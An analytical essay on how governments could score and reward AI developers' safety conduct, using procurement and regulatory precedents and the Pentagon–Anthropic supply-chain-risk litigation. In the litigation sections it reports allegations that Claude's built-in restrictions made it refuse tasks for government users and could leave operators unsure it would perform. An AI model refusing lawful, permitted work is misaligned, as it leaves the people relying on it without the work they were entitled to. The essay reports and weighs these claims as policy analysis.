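People who rate AI developers are in a weaker position than a federal project manager, who works for the customer. An outside evaluator often needs the developer's permission to test a model before release, and may also need computing credits, technical help and answers about how the developer trained the model. A developer that dislikes a report can give the evaluator less time with the next model. This breaks no rule, and the evaluator has no decision to appeal.

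METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, has been unusually open about these terms. In its April 2025 report on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, METR said it had tested the models in a relatively short time with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have drawn out better performance. For METR's report on GPT-5 that August, OpenAI shared more sensitive information than usual in exchange for requiring its communications and legal staff's approval before publication. METR disclosed this and said none of its other published reports had needed such approval. It also says it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

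METR gave up some independence in exchange for access. It learned more about the model, and the company gained a veto over what the public would read. None of this shows that METR softened a finding. But an evaluator can't easily avoid this trade by working with another company, because there are only a few frontier developers. If there are five, losing access to one means losing a fifth of the developers it could evaluate.

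Researchers who have no agreement with a developer may lose their accounts or face legal action for probing its models for safety flaws, because the developer's terms of service can forbid it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) describes this risk and proposes that companies promise not to sue over good-faith research and let independent parties help decide which researchers get protected access.

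Employees know more than either group and have had more to lose. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company, and that those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the story appeared. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses and said it would not enforce them. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has protected certain employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, but not most other employees or outside evaluators.

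### Which protections would carry over

The right of reply carries over most easily. A developer should have a fixed period to correct mistakes and publish its answer next to the rating, but the rating should not require its approval. Protecting trade secrets or dangerous technical details is a fair reason to remove a passage, but someone other than the developer should decide when that reason applies.

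A ban on retaliation that only prohibited a motive would fail in the same way as the Styles memo. A developer can always say that it cut an evaluator's access because of a tight release schedule. The rule would work better if it guaranteed every accredited evaluator a fixed period of access, such as four weeks with each major model before release. A cut to two weeks would then be a breach whatever the reason, and an outsider could check it from the dates.

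Airbnb's system prevented retaliation because each side committed itself before seeing what the other had written. A developer could likewise commit to next year's access before it sees this year's report. It could still retaliate after that year ended, so the commitments would have to overlap, with each new one signed while an earlier one was still in force.

Anonymous averages like eBay's would protect evaluators much less than they protected buyers, who were hidden among hundreds of others. A developer with three evaluators can usually guess which one gave the low score. Averaging may protect employees better, at least in a large company where many people answer the same questions.

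Appeals are worth keeping, but on narrower grounds than the contractors' lawyers want. The Greek contractor's case is a good model: an appeal body should correct wrong dates, misattributed incidents and tests the evaluator misread, and leave reasonable judgements alone. It should also decide quickly, because developers replace their models within months. An appeal that takes two years would end as St. Michael's did, with a ruling on a rating that nobody can change.

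The government could back all of this by making access for evaluators a condition of any reward. But developers would then have reason to fear retaliation from the government. An agency that is angry with a supplier over contract terms, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic, should not decide the supplier's safety rating or hear the appeal against it.

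## When does a bad record lead to exclusion from contracts?

To shut a firm out of federal work altogether, an agency has to debar it, or suspend it during an investigation. The payroll firm could receive several Marginal ratings and keep bidding, though it would lose some competitions and might fail a responsibility determination.

Under the FAR, a senior official, usually someone outside the office that bought the product, decides whether to debar a firm. The official sends the firm a notice of proposed debarment, and from then on agencies may not give it new contracts. The firm has 30 days to respond. If it raises a genuine dispute about facts that no court has settled, the official holds a fact-finding hearing. A debarment applies across the executive branch and appears on a public list. Agencies may let the firm finish contracts it already holds.

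### What debarment is for

Most causes for exclusion involve dishonesty. A conviction or civil judgment for fraud, bribery, price-fixing or tax evasion is enough, because a court has already established the facts. Without one, the official must find that the misconduct more likely happened than not (a "preponderance of the evidence"). A suspension requires only "adequate evidence", enough to support a reasonable belief, and an indictment meets that standard. But a suspension normally lapses after 12 months, or 18 with an extension, unless the government has started legal proceedings.

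An official can also debar a firm for wilfully failing to perform a contract, or for a history of failure or unsatisfactory work on one or more contracts, if the violation is serious enough to justify exclusion. The FAR does not set the number of bad ratings that counts as a history.

Debarment is meant to protect the government, and the FAR forbids agencies to use it as punishment. The official must therefore decide whether the firm is "presently responsible", meaning that the government can safely do business with it now. A company that committed a serious fraud three years ago but has since dismissed the people involved and rebuilt its controls may pass even if one with a smaller offence and the same managers does not. Mitigating factors include reporting the problem voluntarily, cooperating with investigators, paying restitution, disciplining those responsible and adopting new controls.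 Debarments should generally last no more than three years.

Many cases end in an administrative agreement, in which the firm stays eligible and accepts conditions such as an outside monitor, ethics training and regular reports. BP's case is probably the nearest precedent for excluding a company over its safety conduct. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended the oil company from new federal contracts in November 2012, only after BP had agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 workers. The agency lifted the suspension about 16 months later, in March 2014, under a five-year agreement that covered safety, ethics and corporate governance, with an independent auditor to check compliance.

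### How often agencies use it

The federal Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee counted roughly 1,250 debarments in fiscal 2020, down from about 1,900 in fiscal 2014. Even if each 2020 debarment had involved a separate contractor, the total would be under 1 percent of the 160,000 firms GAO counted in 2007. The true share is lower because the totals include individuals, related companies and recipients of federal grants.

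The totals also combine all causes, so they do not show how often contractors are excluded for poor performance. Such exclusions are probably uncommon, because an official who wants to prove a history of bad work needs ratings and deficiency letters that project managers often fail to write. A fraud case can instead rest on a conviction that prosecutors have already obtained.

AEY, a small Miami arms dealer, is probably the munitions firm in GAO's example. Despite its earlier defaults, the Army suspended it only in March 2008, after accusing it of misrepresenting the origin of Chinese-made ammunition.

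### Are some suppliers too important to exclude?

Critics say that debarment works only against small firms, because the government depends too heavily on large ones to exclude them. Stevenson and Wagoner (2011) made this argument about foreign bribery in *FCPA Sanctions: Too Big to Debar?* The threat of debarment does little to deter a company that knows the government needs it too much to follow through.

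Boeing is the usual example of a company excluded for a bad record. In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing space units after finding that the company had held thousands of pages of documents from its rival Lockheed Martin during a competition for rocket launches. The Air Force also moved seven launches, worth about $1 billion, to Lockheed Martin. But the suspension did not cover the rest of Boeing's defence business, and the Air Force granted waivers when it wanted a Boeing rocket. It lifted the suspension after about 20 months.

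Tillipman (2012) answered the critics in *A House of Cards Falls* by appealing to the purpose of the rule. If exclusion is only meant to protect the government, a large firm that replaces its managers and accepts monitoring has removed the reason to exclude it. Large firms can afford such reforms, so one would expect them to settle more often than small ones, even if officials treated everyone alike. Boeing's case supports both sides. Losing seven launches was a real cost, and suspending one division gave the Air Force an option between doing nothing and losing a major supplier. But the waivers show how the threat of exclusion weakens when there are only two sellers. A government buying frontier AI models is in a similar position, with perhaps five sellers whose products are not fully interchangeable.

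### Published performance in the UK

The UK's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, ties performance more closely to exclusion. For most contracts above £5 million, the public body must set and publish at least three key performance indicators. At least once a year, it must assess the supplier against them on a scale from "Good" to "Inadequate" and publish the result. It must also publish a notice when a serious breach leads to termination, damages or a settlement, or when a supplier has had a proper chance to improve but hasn't done so.

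Those same events are grounds for exclusion, so another public body can reject the supplier's bid, generally for five years, if it decides that the problem is continuing or likely to recur. Like the American test of present responsibility, this allows a firm that has reformed to compete for contracts again. A minister can also put a supplier on a central debarment list, but if the listing is for poor performance, each buyer can still decide whether to exclude the supplier.

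Competitors, journalists and other buyers can see and question a published grade, which is an advantage over CPARS. But the grades are harder to compare because each contract has its own indicators. One supplier's "Good" may mean that its software was available 99.9 percent of the time, while another's may mean that it answered emails within two days. Buyers can also choose targets that the supplier will easily meet, and an official who hesitates to give a bad grade in private may hesitate more in public. The act has applied for less than two years, and many of the contracts it covers run longer than that.

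### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government has excluded one frontier developer, Anthropic, but not through debarment or a poor rating. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that the company received a Top Secret facility clearance with those terms in place.

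In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

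Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later. On March 3 Hegseth signed a formal determination under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the determination in two courts on March 9, because each statute has its own process for judicial review.

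#### The case for the designation

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation, and that the Department would be running a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. He also objected that Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law, had sought a role in approving operational decisions, had become hostile in the press during negotiations, and had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

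The Pentagon has reason for concern even without a risk of sabotage. A commander who relies on a model has to know that it will work, and a supplier that decides which lawful missions it will support adds a doubt that other suppliers do not. Thayer (2026) made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, writing for a think tank that supports the administration's position. Testing may not remove the doubt. According to Huamani (2026) in *Judge*, Justice Department lawyers told the California court that AI models are too vast and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware.

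#### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin rejected these arguments on August 27. The first statute, section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit that definition. According to evidence the government did not rebut, the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

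Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memo counted the company's statements to the press as part of the risk. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a contract and said "we are very close here". Lin thought it hard to believe that officials would seek a deal with a company they feared would commit sabotage. She also held that Anthropic should have had a hearing before the exclusion took effect, and that the Pentagon had not shown why milder measures would not be enough. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose another AI supplier.

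Her ruling struck down the section 3252 designation. It also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

#### The appeals court ruling

The second statute, section 4713, is part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use. On September 25, 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under this law.

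The two judges held that the statute requires no bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that they read "manipulate" as skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow something. (CCIA, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in court.) On this reading, a company that builds limits into its model and can refuse some uses poses a risk the law covers, even if the limits are open and well-meant. The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed.

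Lin had interpreted similar evidence differently. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from a commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. The overseas dispute began with an Anthropic executive's comment to another supplier. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that the Pentagon gave Anthropic more work during the years it campaigned for AI safety, and acted against it only when the contract talks failed. The majority also found the procedure fair, because the statute lets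 an agency act first and hear the company afterwards when the need is urgent.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and did not address the free-speech claim. She concluded from the text and legislative history that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who subvert technology by deception. She warned that the majority's definition would make any contractor a supply-chain risk if it is able and willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Her reading gives "manipulate" a meaning closer to the verbs beside it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". The majority's best textual point is that Congress applied "maliciously" to only one of the verbs.

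The majority has good grounds in the timeline for saying that Anthropic's advocacy alone did not trigger the exclusion. The March 4 email also fits the majority's account, since a signed contract would have ended the dispute. But Michael's memo is direct evidence that public criticism counted against the company, and a failed negotiation does not explain why Hegseth forbade contractors to buy Claude for work unrelated to the military. The appeals court was not ruling on that wider ban.

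On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so. For now, Anthropic is excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under section 4713, but Lin's ruling lets other agencies use Claude and military contractors use it in their other business.

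#### Why this is not debarment

Officials did not find that Anthropic had committed fraud or performed a contract badly. According to evidence in the California case, the company's government customers had given it only positive feedback, apart from the dispute over restrictions.

| | Debarment | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Misconduct or serious contract failure by a firm that is not presently responsible | Risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Risk that any person may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
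| Reach | New contracts across the executive branch | The Pentagon's national security systems | The agency's covered technology purchases, including subcontracts |
| Firm's chance to respond | Before the final decision, though new awards stop at the notice | The statute requires none beforehand | Beforehand, unless the agency head finds an urgent need |

A debarred firm can regain eligibility by showing that it has changed. Anthropic could have removed the Pentagon's objection only by accepting a contract term it considered unsafe.

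### What exclusion can do for a safety record

Exclusion is a poor reward for safety because a developer is either excluded or not. If a government barred every developer that scored below 30 out of 100, a developer at 70 would gain nothing by reaching 80. The incentive is even weaker when officials can choose whether to exclude. Suppose they would exclude a developer for a certain lapse one time in 20, and exclusion would cost it $200 million in profit. The expected loss is $10 million, so a company that looked only at the money would not spend $15 million to prevent the lapse. Exclusion is better suited to a few severe cases, such as falsified test results, where the government would not want the supplier at any price.

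The Anthropic dispute is a harder case because the buyer and the developer disagreed about which conduct was safe. Anthropic thought it dangerous to let Claude control weapons without human supervision. The Pentagon thought a model that might refuse a lawful order was dangerous, and Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. A single safety score would have to count the same restriction as either a merit or a fault, so whoever ran the scoring could settle the dispute by choosing which.

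A record could avoid this by listing a developer's restrictions on use without scoring them. It would score only conduct that both sides want, such as testing a model before release and reporting its failures honestly. The Pentagon could still turn down a supplier whose terms it disliked, as Lin agreed it may, but the refusal would not lower the safety score that other buyers see.

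## Have other programmes rewarded good safety records, and did it work?

The best evidence that a buyer can improve safety by scoring its suppliers comes from Rome. Acea, a utility with about 1.6 million customers, hires contractors to maintain and upgrade its power grid. In 2007, after fatal accidents on such jobs, it began checking contractors against a fixed list of safety and quality standards. It then told them the results would count in future tenders. The share of checks they passed rose from 25 percent to about 90 percent. Several American programmes have also offered benefits for a good record, but none has comparable evidence of success.

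### Points for safety in an Italian tender

Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023), in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, followed Acea's contractors for ten years, through 8,974 audits of 73 firms. Acea's engineers visited work sites with a tablet listing 136 items, such as whether workers had helmets, whether signs warned of the work and whether the machinery was adequate. They marked each item as a pass, a fail or impossible to inspect, and a typical visit covered 34 items. Every week Acea randomly chose which active sites to visit. It also picked the three-person teams at random from about 12 engineers, which made it harder for a contractor to befriend or bribe its inspectors.

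Acea combined the results into an index from 0 to 1, the weighted share of items a firm had passed over the previous 12 months. The more important items counted up to five times as much as the least important. A bid's total score was

S = 0.75 × discount + 0.25 × index

where the discount is the fraction a firm takes off the maximum price that Acea has set. Suppose the maximum is €500,000. A careful firm with an index of 0.92 offers a 25 percent discount, and a sloppier one with an index of 0.80 offers 28 percent. The careful firm scores 0.4175 and the sloppier one 0.41, so Acea pays €375,000 instead of €360,000 and gets the contractor with the better record. A firm with fewer than seven audits in the past year received the average index of the other bidders, so newcomers were neither helped nor harmed much.

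The new audits began on October 16, 2007, but Acea didn't tell contractors their purpose until December 20. In those nine weeks, firms passed about a quarter of the checks. Acea then held four more meetings over 13 months, where it told each firm its own index privately and showed everyone the distribution of indexes. By the first scored auction, in 2010, firms were passing more than 80 percent of the checks. For site safety checks alone, the pass rate was 31 percent before the announcement, 75 percent between the announcement and the first scored auction, and 92 percent while the scores counted in auctions.

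Most of the improvement therefore came before anyone had won a contract because of their score. By the time scores counted in auctions, there was less improvement left to reward. In the 34 scored auctions the researchers analysed, every bidder had an index above 0.76. The average winner's index was only about 2 points (out of 100) higher than the average bidder's, which was worth less than 1 percentage point of discount.

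### Did the scores cause the improvement?

The timing strongly suggests that they did. Andreyanov and colleagues ran a statistical test that looks for sudden shifts in a series without a date being specified in advance, and it found one in the month of the first announcement. Contractors also improved most on the items with high weights. Before the announcement, they were more likely to fail these items than those with low weights, and afterwards they were more likely to pass them. A general rise in care, or nervousness about the new tablets, would not explain that reversal.

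The weak point is the baseline, which covers only nine weeks. The pass rates also have no control group, because nobody audited other utilities' contractors with the same list. The auditors worked for Acea and knew that their marks would soon matter, so some may have become more lenient.

Blackouts are a useful check because they were not part of the index and the national regulator collected the figures. Compared with other Italian electricity distributors, Acea cut the time its customers spent in long blackouts by about 43 minutes a year after 2007. Leakage from its water network, which the reform didn't cover, did not improve relative to other utilities. The comparison has only one reformed company, so another change Acea made to its electricity business at the same time could explain part of the result. Still, the blackout figures make it unlikely that the whole improvement was only in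 the auditors' records.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The researchers calculated that the reform prevented 0.54 to 0.82 deaths a year, using a rule of thumb from industrial safety that 200,000 to 300,000 small lapses produce one death. They did not count accidents before and after the reform. When they searched local newspapers, they found four deaths on Acea jobs in 15 years, or about one every four years, so the calculated benefit is probably too high.

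An earlier version of the study, *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016), attributed the gains mainly to the same contractors taking more care, rather than to better firms replacing worse ones. The later data mostly support this. Of the 70 firms that bid before the announcement, 36 never bid again, but they left gradually, and their winning bids had been similar to those of the firms that stayed.

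### What did it cost?

Acea probably did not pay much more for the safer work. Its winning discounts first rose by 6 to 7 percentage points relative to those of other Italian buyers, meaning that prices fell. Andreyanov and colleagues think contractors bid low to win jobs because only a firm with a job could be audited and build up a score. Once most firms had good scores, discounts fell back to about their old level. When the scored auctions began, discounts rose again, to 3 to 5 points above their level before the reform.

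The estimate for the middle period is too imprecise to rule out a price increase of 7 percent of the maximum price, or a similar fall. But in the researchers' worst case, calculated from the raw averages, Acea paid €2.18 million a year more, which is less than the €6.6 million a year at which they valued the shorter blackouts alone.

According to the study, contractors did better work for no more money because scoring squeezed their profits. Under price-only bidding, a low-cost firm can bid well above its costs and still win. When the formula includes an index, an expensive but careful firm becomes a serious rival, and both have to cut their margins. In the study's model, the winner loses about 12 percent of its profit on each auction, before counting what firms had spent to improve.

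Contractors objected, and Acea's staff disagreed about whether Italian and European law allowed a buyer to score a firm's past instead of its bid. In 2011, after about a year, Acea dropped the scoring and returned to price-only auctions, but it kept the audits and let inspectors suspend work if they found major problems. Pass rates stayed at about 90 percent until the data end in 2017. The promise of future contracts may therefore have been needed to start the improvement but not to maintain it, once firms had bought the equipment and inspectors could stop a job.

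### Two American schemes built on existing records

The US Navy tried to reward suppliers for good CPARS ratings. In April 2013 it announced the Superior Supplier Incentive Program, a renamed version of an earlier plan that had stalled. The Navy would use the ratings to identify its best suppliers and offer them better contract terms. According to Jackson Kelly's *If at First You Don't Succeed, Try a New Title*, superior supplier status would not be a factor in source selection, so it could not directly help a firm win a contract.

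When it published its results, the U.S. Navy explained that officials had used three years of ratings to sort suppliers' business units into three tiers. The Defense Department extended the programme to the Army and Air Force in June 2014. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Key defense suppliers recognized for stellar delivery to warfighters*, each service rated the parts of its 25 largest contractors separately, so one division of a company could be in the top tier and another in the bottom.

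The reward was small and vague. Federal News Network's *DLA gives out gold stars to suppliers* reported that the Navy invited its nine top suppliers to propose ways to cut red tape in their existing contracts. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for all the services, named 40 superior suppliers of its own. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, presented the tiers mainly as feedback to help firms compare themselves with their peers. The services were still publishing lists in 2016, according to Federal News Network, but there seems to be no study of whether the tiers changed suppliers' performance.

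A larger reward would still have relied on CPARS grades, which rarely fall below Satisfactory and mostly leave out safety unless the contract covers it. A unit's place in the top tier could depend on how readily its raters gave a grade of Very Good.

President Obama's Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces order of July 2014 dealt with safety more directly. According to the legal news site JD Supra, firms seeking federal contracts worth at least $500,000 would have had to disclose any violations of 14 labour laws over the previous three years, including laws on wages and workplace safety. Contracting officers would have considered these disclosures when deciding whether a firm was responsible enough to hire. A firm with a clean record would have avoided questions about violations, but it would not have gained any points over a rival.

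Supporters such as the National Employment Law Project saw the order as protection against employers who underpay workers and neglect safety (*On President Trump Approving the Repeal of the Fair Pay and Safe*, 2017). Opponents called it a blacklist. Their best argument was that firms had to report decisions that were not yet final, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal Contractor Blacklisting Rules Repealed* points out. An inspector's citation would have counted against a firm that was still contesting it and might later win.

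A federal court in Texas blocked the disclosure rules in October 2016, the day before they were due to take effect, according to JD Supra. Congress then voted to repeal them, and President Trump signed the repeal in March 2017. Agencies may not issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorises it, according to Jackson Kelly's *Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces Regulations Nullified*. Because the scheme never ran, nobody knows whether it would have made workplaces safer. A record of AI developers' conduct would face the same objection if it treated allegations as findings, and could avoid much of it by marking which entries are final.

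### Rewarding good performers with fewer inspections

Two American regulators offered companies less oversight as a reward. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran Performance Track from 2000 to 2009 and admitted 783 facilities. Members received public praise, a low priority for routine inspections and lighter reporting duties, and they could store hazardous waste on site for two or three times the usual period. In return, they had to comply substantially with the law, run a system for managing their environmental effects, and make progress towards goals they chose themselves.

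EPA called Performance Track members top performers, but it had no way of knowing whether they were. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) found that members stood out most for their enthusiasm for dealing with government and community groups. It found little evidence that they had better environmental results than similar facilities outside the programme.

*Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition*, a later paper by the same researchers, Coglianese and Nash, gives more detail and also covers workplace safety. EPA admitted 75 percent of applicants and judged each application on its own, without comparing the facility to any that had not applied. The facilities EPA admitted released fewer pounds of toxic chemicals than the applicants it did not admit, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers weighted the chemicals by how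 dangerous they were.

To see what set members apart, the researchers interviewed managers at five member plants and five similar plants that had never applied. All ten had clean compliance records for at least the previous two years, and nine had reduced their toxic releases. Managers at the member plants said their bosses wanted to join and valued the recognition. Managers at the other plants thought their bosses would care little about it and that the paperwork would distract from running the business. Ten plants is a small sample, but a survey of 3,947 facilities had similar results.

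EPA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, made a rougher comparison in 2007. Most of the members it sampled did better than their industry's average, but 37 percent had more compliance problems than average and 19 percent released more toxic chemicals. Only 2 of 30 had met all their goals within three years. EPA replied that the goals were meant to be ambitious and that members had met over half of them. But when firms choose their own targets, a facility that meets easy goals looks better than one that meets most of its ambitious goals.

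The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982, and they had about 2,220 member sites at the end of 2015. Member sites can fly a special flag and come off OSHA's list for routine inspections, though OSHA still investigates complaints, deaths and serious injuries. Before admitting a site, OSHA usually sends a team for about four days to look around, interview workers and check the safety programme. Performance Track applicants were generally checked much less closely.

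Members of the main tier must also have injury rates below their industry's average, but the test is lenient because a site's three-year average only has to be below the industry's rate for any one of the previous three years. The petroleum industry's rate was 2.5 in 1999, 3.7 in 2000 and 1.4 in 2001. A site with a rate of 3.0 every year would have passed, although it was worse than the industry in two of the three years. The site's own managers also keep the injury log, and such logs can miss cases.

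GAO examined the programmes in 2009 and found that 12 percent of sites had at least one injury rate above their industry's average. Member sites had 32 fatal accidents between 2003 and 2008, and OSHA let 17 of those sites remain members. One of the 17 had three separate fatal accidents. OSHA cited another for seven serious violations after a death, and for one violation involving discrepancies in its injury log. OSHA had no policy requiring its regional offices to record what they decided after a death, or why.

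These findings show that OSHA was slow to remove members, but not that members were more dangerous than other workplaces. Showing that would require knowing how many people worked at the sites and how many deaths to expect among them. Most sites had below-average injury rates, though it is unclear how much of that came from the programme and how much from safe sites choosing to apply. Coglianese and Nash found that four of OSHA's regional offices had approved between 83 and 99 percent of applications, and that OSHA had expelled only 31 sites in 33 years.

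Both programmes rewarded sites with fewer routine inspections, which also left regulators with less evidence of whether those sites still deserved their status. OSHA re-evaluated sites only every three to five years, and gave those whose injury rates had risen two more years to bring them down. Its inspector general found in 2013 that sites could stay in the programme with above-average rates for five or six years.

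### Nuclear plants and their insurer

US nuclear operators have an arrangement closer to Acea's, with regular inspections by outsiders and a financial benefit for doing well. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate one another. A team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants visits each site about every two years, watches the work for roughly two weeks and grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers the grades when setting premiums.

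INPO tells the company's chief executive the grades but keeps them from the public, and the chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare. Confidentiality makes staff more willing to admit problems to the team. The operators also have an unusually strong reason to care about one another's safety, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and federal law can make every reactor owner contribute to the damages.

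Plants have become much more reliable since then. In 1980 a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because something had gone wrong, and by 2000 this happened less than once a year. But the government regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and stationed inspectors at every plant. Deregulated electricity markets later gave owners more to gain from keeping reactors running. Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of the grades from the effects of these changes. The effect of the premiums is even harder to isolate because outsiders cannot see the grades.

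The system has also failed at times. INPO privately criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting it to change, and in 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only the thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught it. Peach Bottom suggests that a private grade and a higher premium may not change a company whose managers ignore criticism, at least until someone with the power to close the plant steps in.

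### Inspection, checklists and the size of the reward

| Programme | Who checked, and how often | Criteria | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acea | The buyer's engineers, over 900 audits a year | 136 fixed items | A quarter of the bid score | Pass rate rose from 25 to about 90 percent |
| Superior Supplier | Contract officials, usually yearly | CPARS grades | Praise and less red tape | No known measure of its effect |
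| 2014 order | Labour agencies, with firms disclosing the findings | Violations of 14 laws | No extra scrutiny | Never took effect |
| Performance Track | EPA, with visits to some members | Goals chosen by the facility | Praise, fewer inspections, lighter rules | Little sign that members did better than similar sites |
| Voluntary Protection Programs | OSHA, at entry and every three to five years | Injury rates and a safety programme | Praise and fewer inspections | 12 percent of sites had an above-average injury rate |
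| Nuclear plants | Industry teams, about every two years | Shared standards, applied with judgement | Lower insurance premiums | Plants improved, for several possible reasons |

The evidence most clearly supports frequent outside inspection. Acea's contractors had little chance to raise their scores without improving safety, because they did not report anything themselves. The American regulators relied much more on what members told them between visits. But Acea's first nine weeks suggest that inspection without consequences does little, since auditors were already inspecting the contractors, who still failed three-quarters of the checks.

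A fixed checklist helped because contractors knew exactly what to fix. They concentrated on the items worth the most points, which would have been a problem if Acea had left out something important or weighted it badly. That risk is smaller with a list of 136 items that covers most of the job than with a list of ten. INPO's teams use more judgement, which lets them notice a complacent control room crew that passes every formal test but makes their grades harder for anyone else to verify.

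It is much less clear how large a reward can be before firms start to corrupt the record. None of these programmes tested rewards of different sizes. Acea's reward was worth a lot to contractors that depended on Acea for work, and the researchers heard of no corruption among the auditors, so a sizeable reward can apparently leave the record intact when the firm does not supply the data. The same reward attached to OSHA's injury logs would give managers a strong reason to leave injuries out.

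### What would work with only five developers?

A government could copy Acea's audits even with only a handful of AI developers to check. The precision of a firm's score depends on how many checks the firm gets, not on how many other firms there are. With 12 audits a year of 34 items each, a developer would have 408 results. If it passed 80 percent, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points (√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 408)), or somewhat more because failures tend to cluster within an audit. Acea picked building sites at random, and a government could pick model releases or promised safeguards to examine in the same way.

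The gains might be smaller for AI developers, though. Acea started from a very low base, partly because Italian courts were so slow that it had never enforced the penalties in its contracts. Many of the items it checked, such as helmets and signs, were also cheap to fix. AI developers may already do the easy things, and a test for dangerous capabilities is harder to mark as a pass or fail than a check for helmets.

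The favourable effect on prices depends on many firms competing. Acea's auctions attracted between 11 and 14 bidders on average, enough for careful firms to put pressure on cheap ones. With perhaps five AI developers, whose products differ, the safest might charge more. A government should expect to pay something for extra safety, even though Acea may not have.

OSHA's comparison with an industry average would also work badly. With only five developers, each would make up a fifth of the average it has to beat, and if all of them were careless, the least careless would still look good. A fixed standard would avoid both problems.

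EPA could not compare Performance Track's members with thousands of facilities that never applied. A government could more easily avoid this problem with frontier AI developers, because there are few enough to assess them all, whether or not they apply for a reward. It would then at least know whether the applicants were safer than the rest. But if access is voluntary, the government could judge a developer that refuses inspectors only on public information.

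INPO shows that peer evaluation can last for decades in an industry with few owners, but its teams rely on engineers from other plants. Most nuclear operators were not competing for the same customers when they set up INPO, whereas AI developers are direct rivals and would hesitate to let each other's staff study an unreleased model. Independent inspectors could evaluate developers instead, but they would need enough technical knowledge to challenge the developer's experts.

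It would be hard to tell whether a reward had worked, because there are too few similar developers to compare. A government could instead compare items, as in the Acea study. It could audit 100 items from the start but reward only 50, chosen at random, for the first year. If developers improved on the rewarded items and not on the others, the reward would probably be the reason. Developers might neglect the unrewarded items, so the government should leave the most dangerous failures out of the experiment.

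## What can counts of accidents and incidents show?

A government that rewards safety wants fewer serious accidents, so the obvious way to judge a company is to count its accidents. These counts are informative across a whole industry over decades, but one company usually has so few accidents in a year or two that luck strongly affects its ranking. The counts also depend on how hard the company looks for its accidents and how many it admits to.

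### Injury rates in construction

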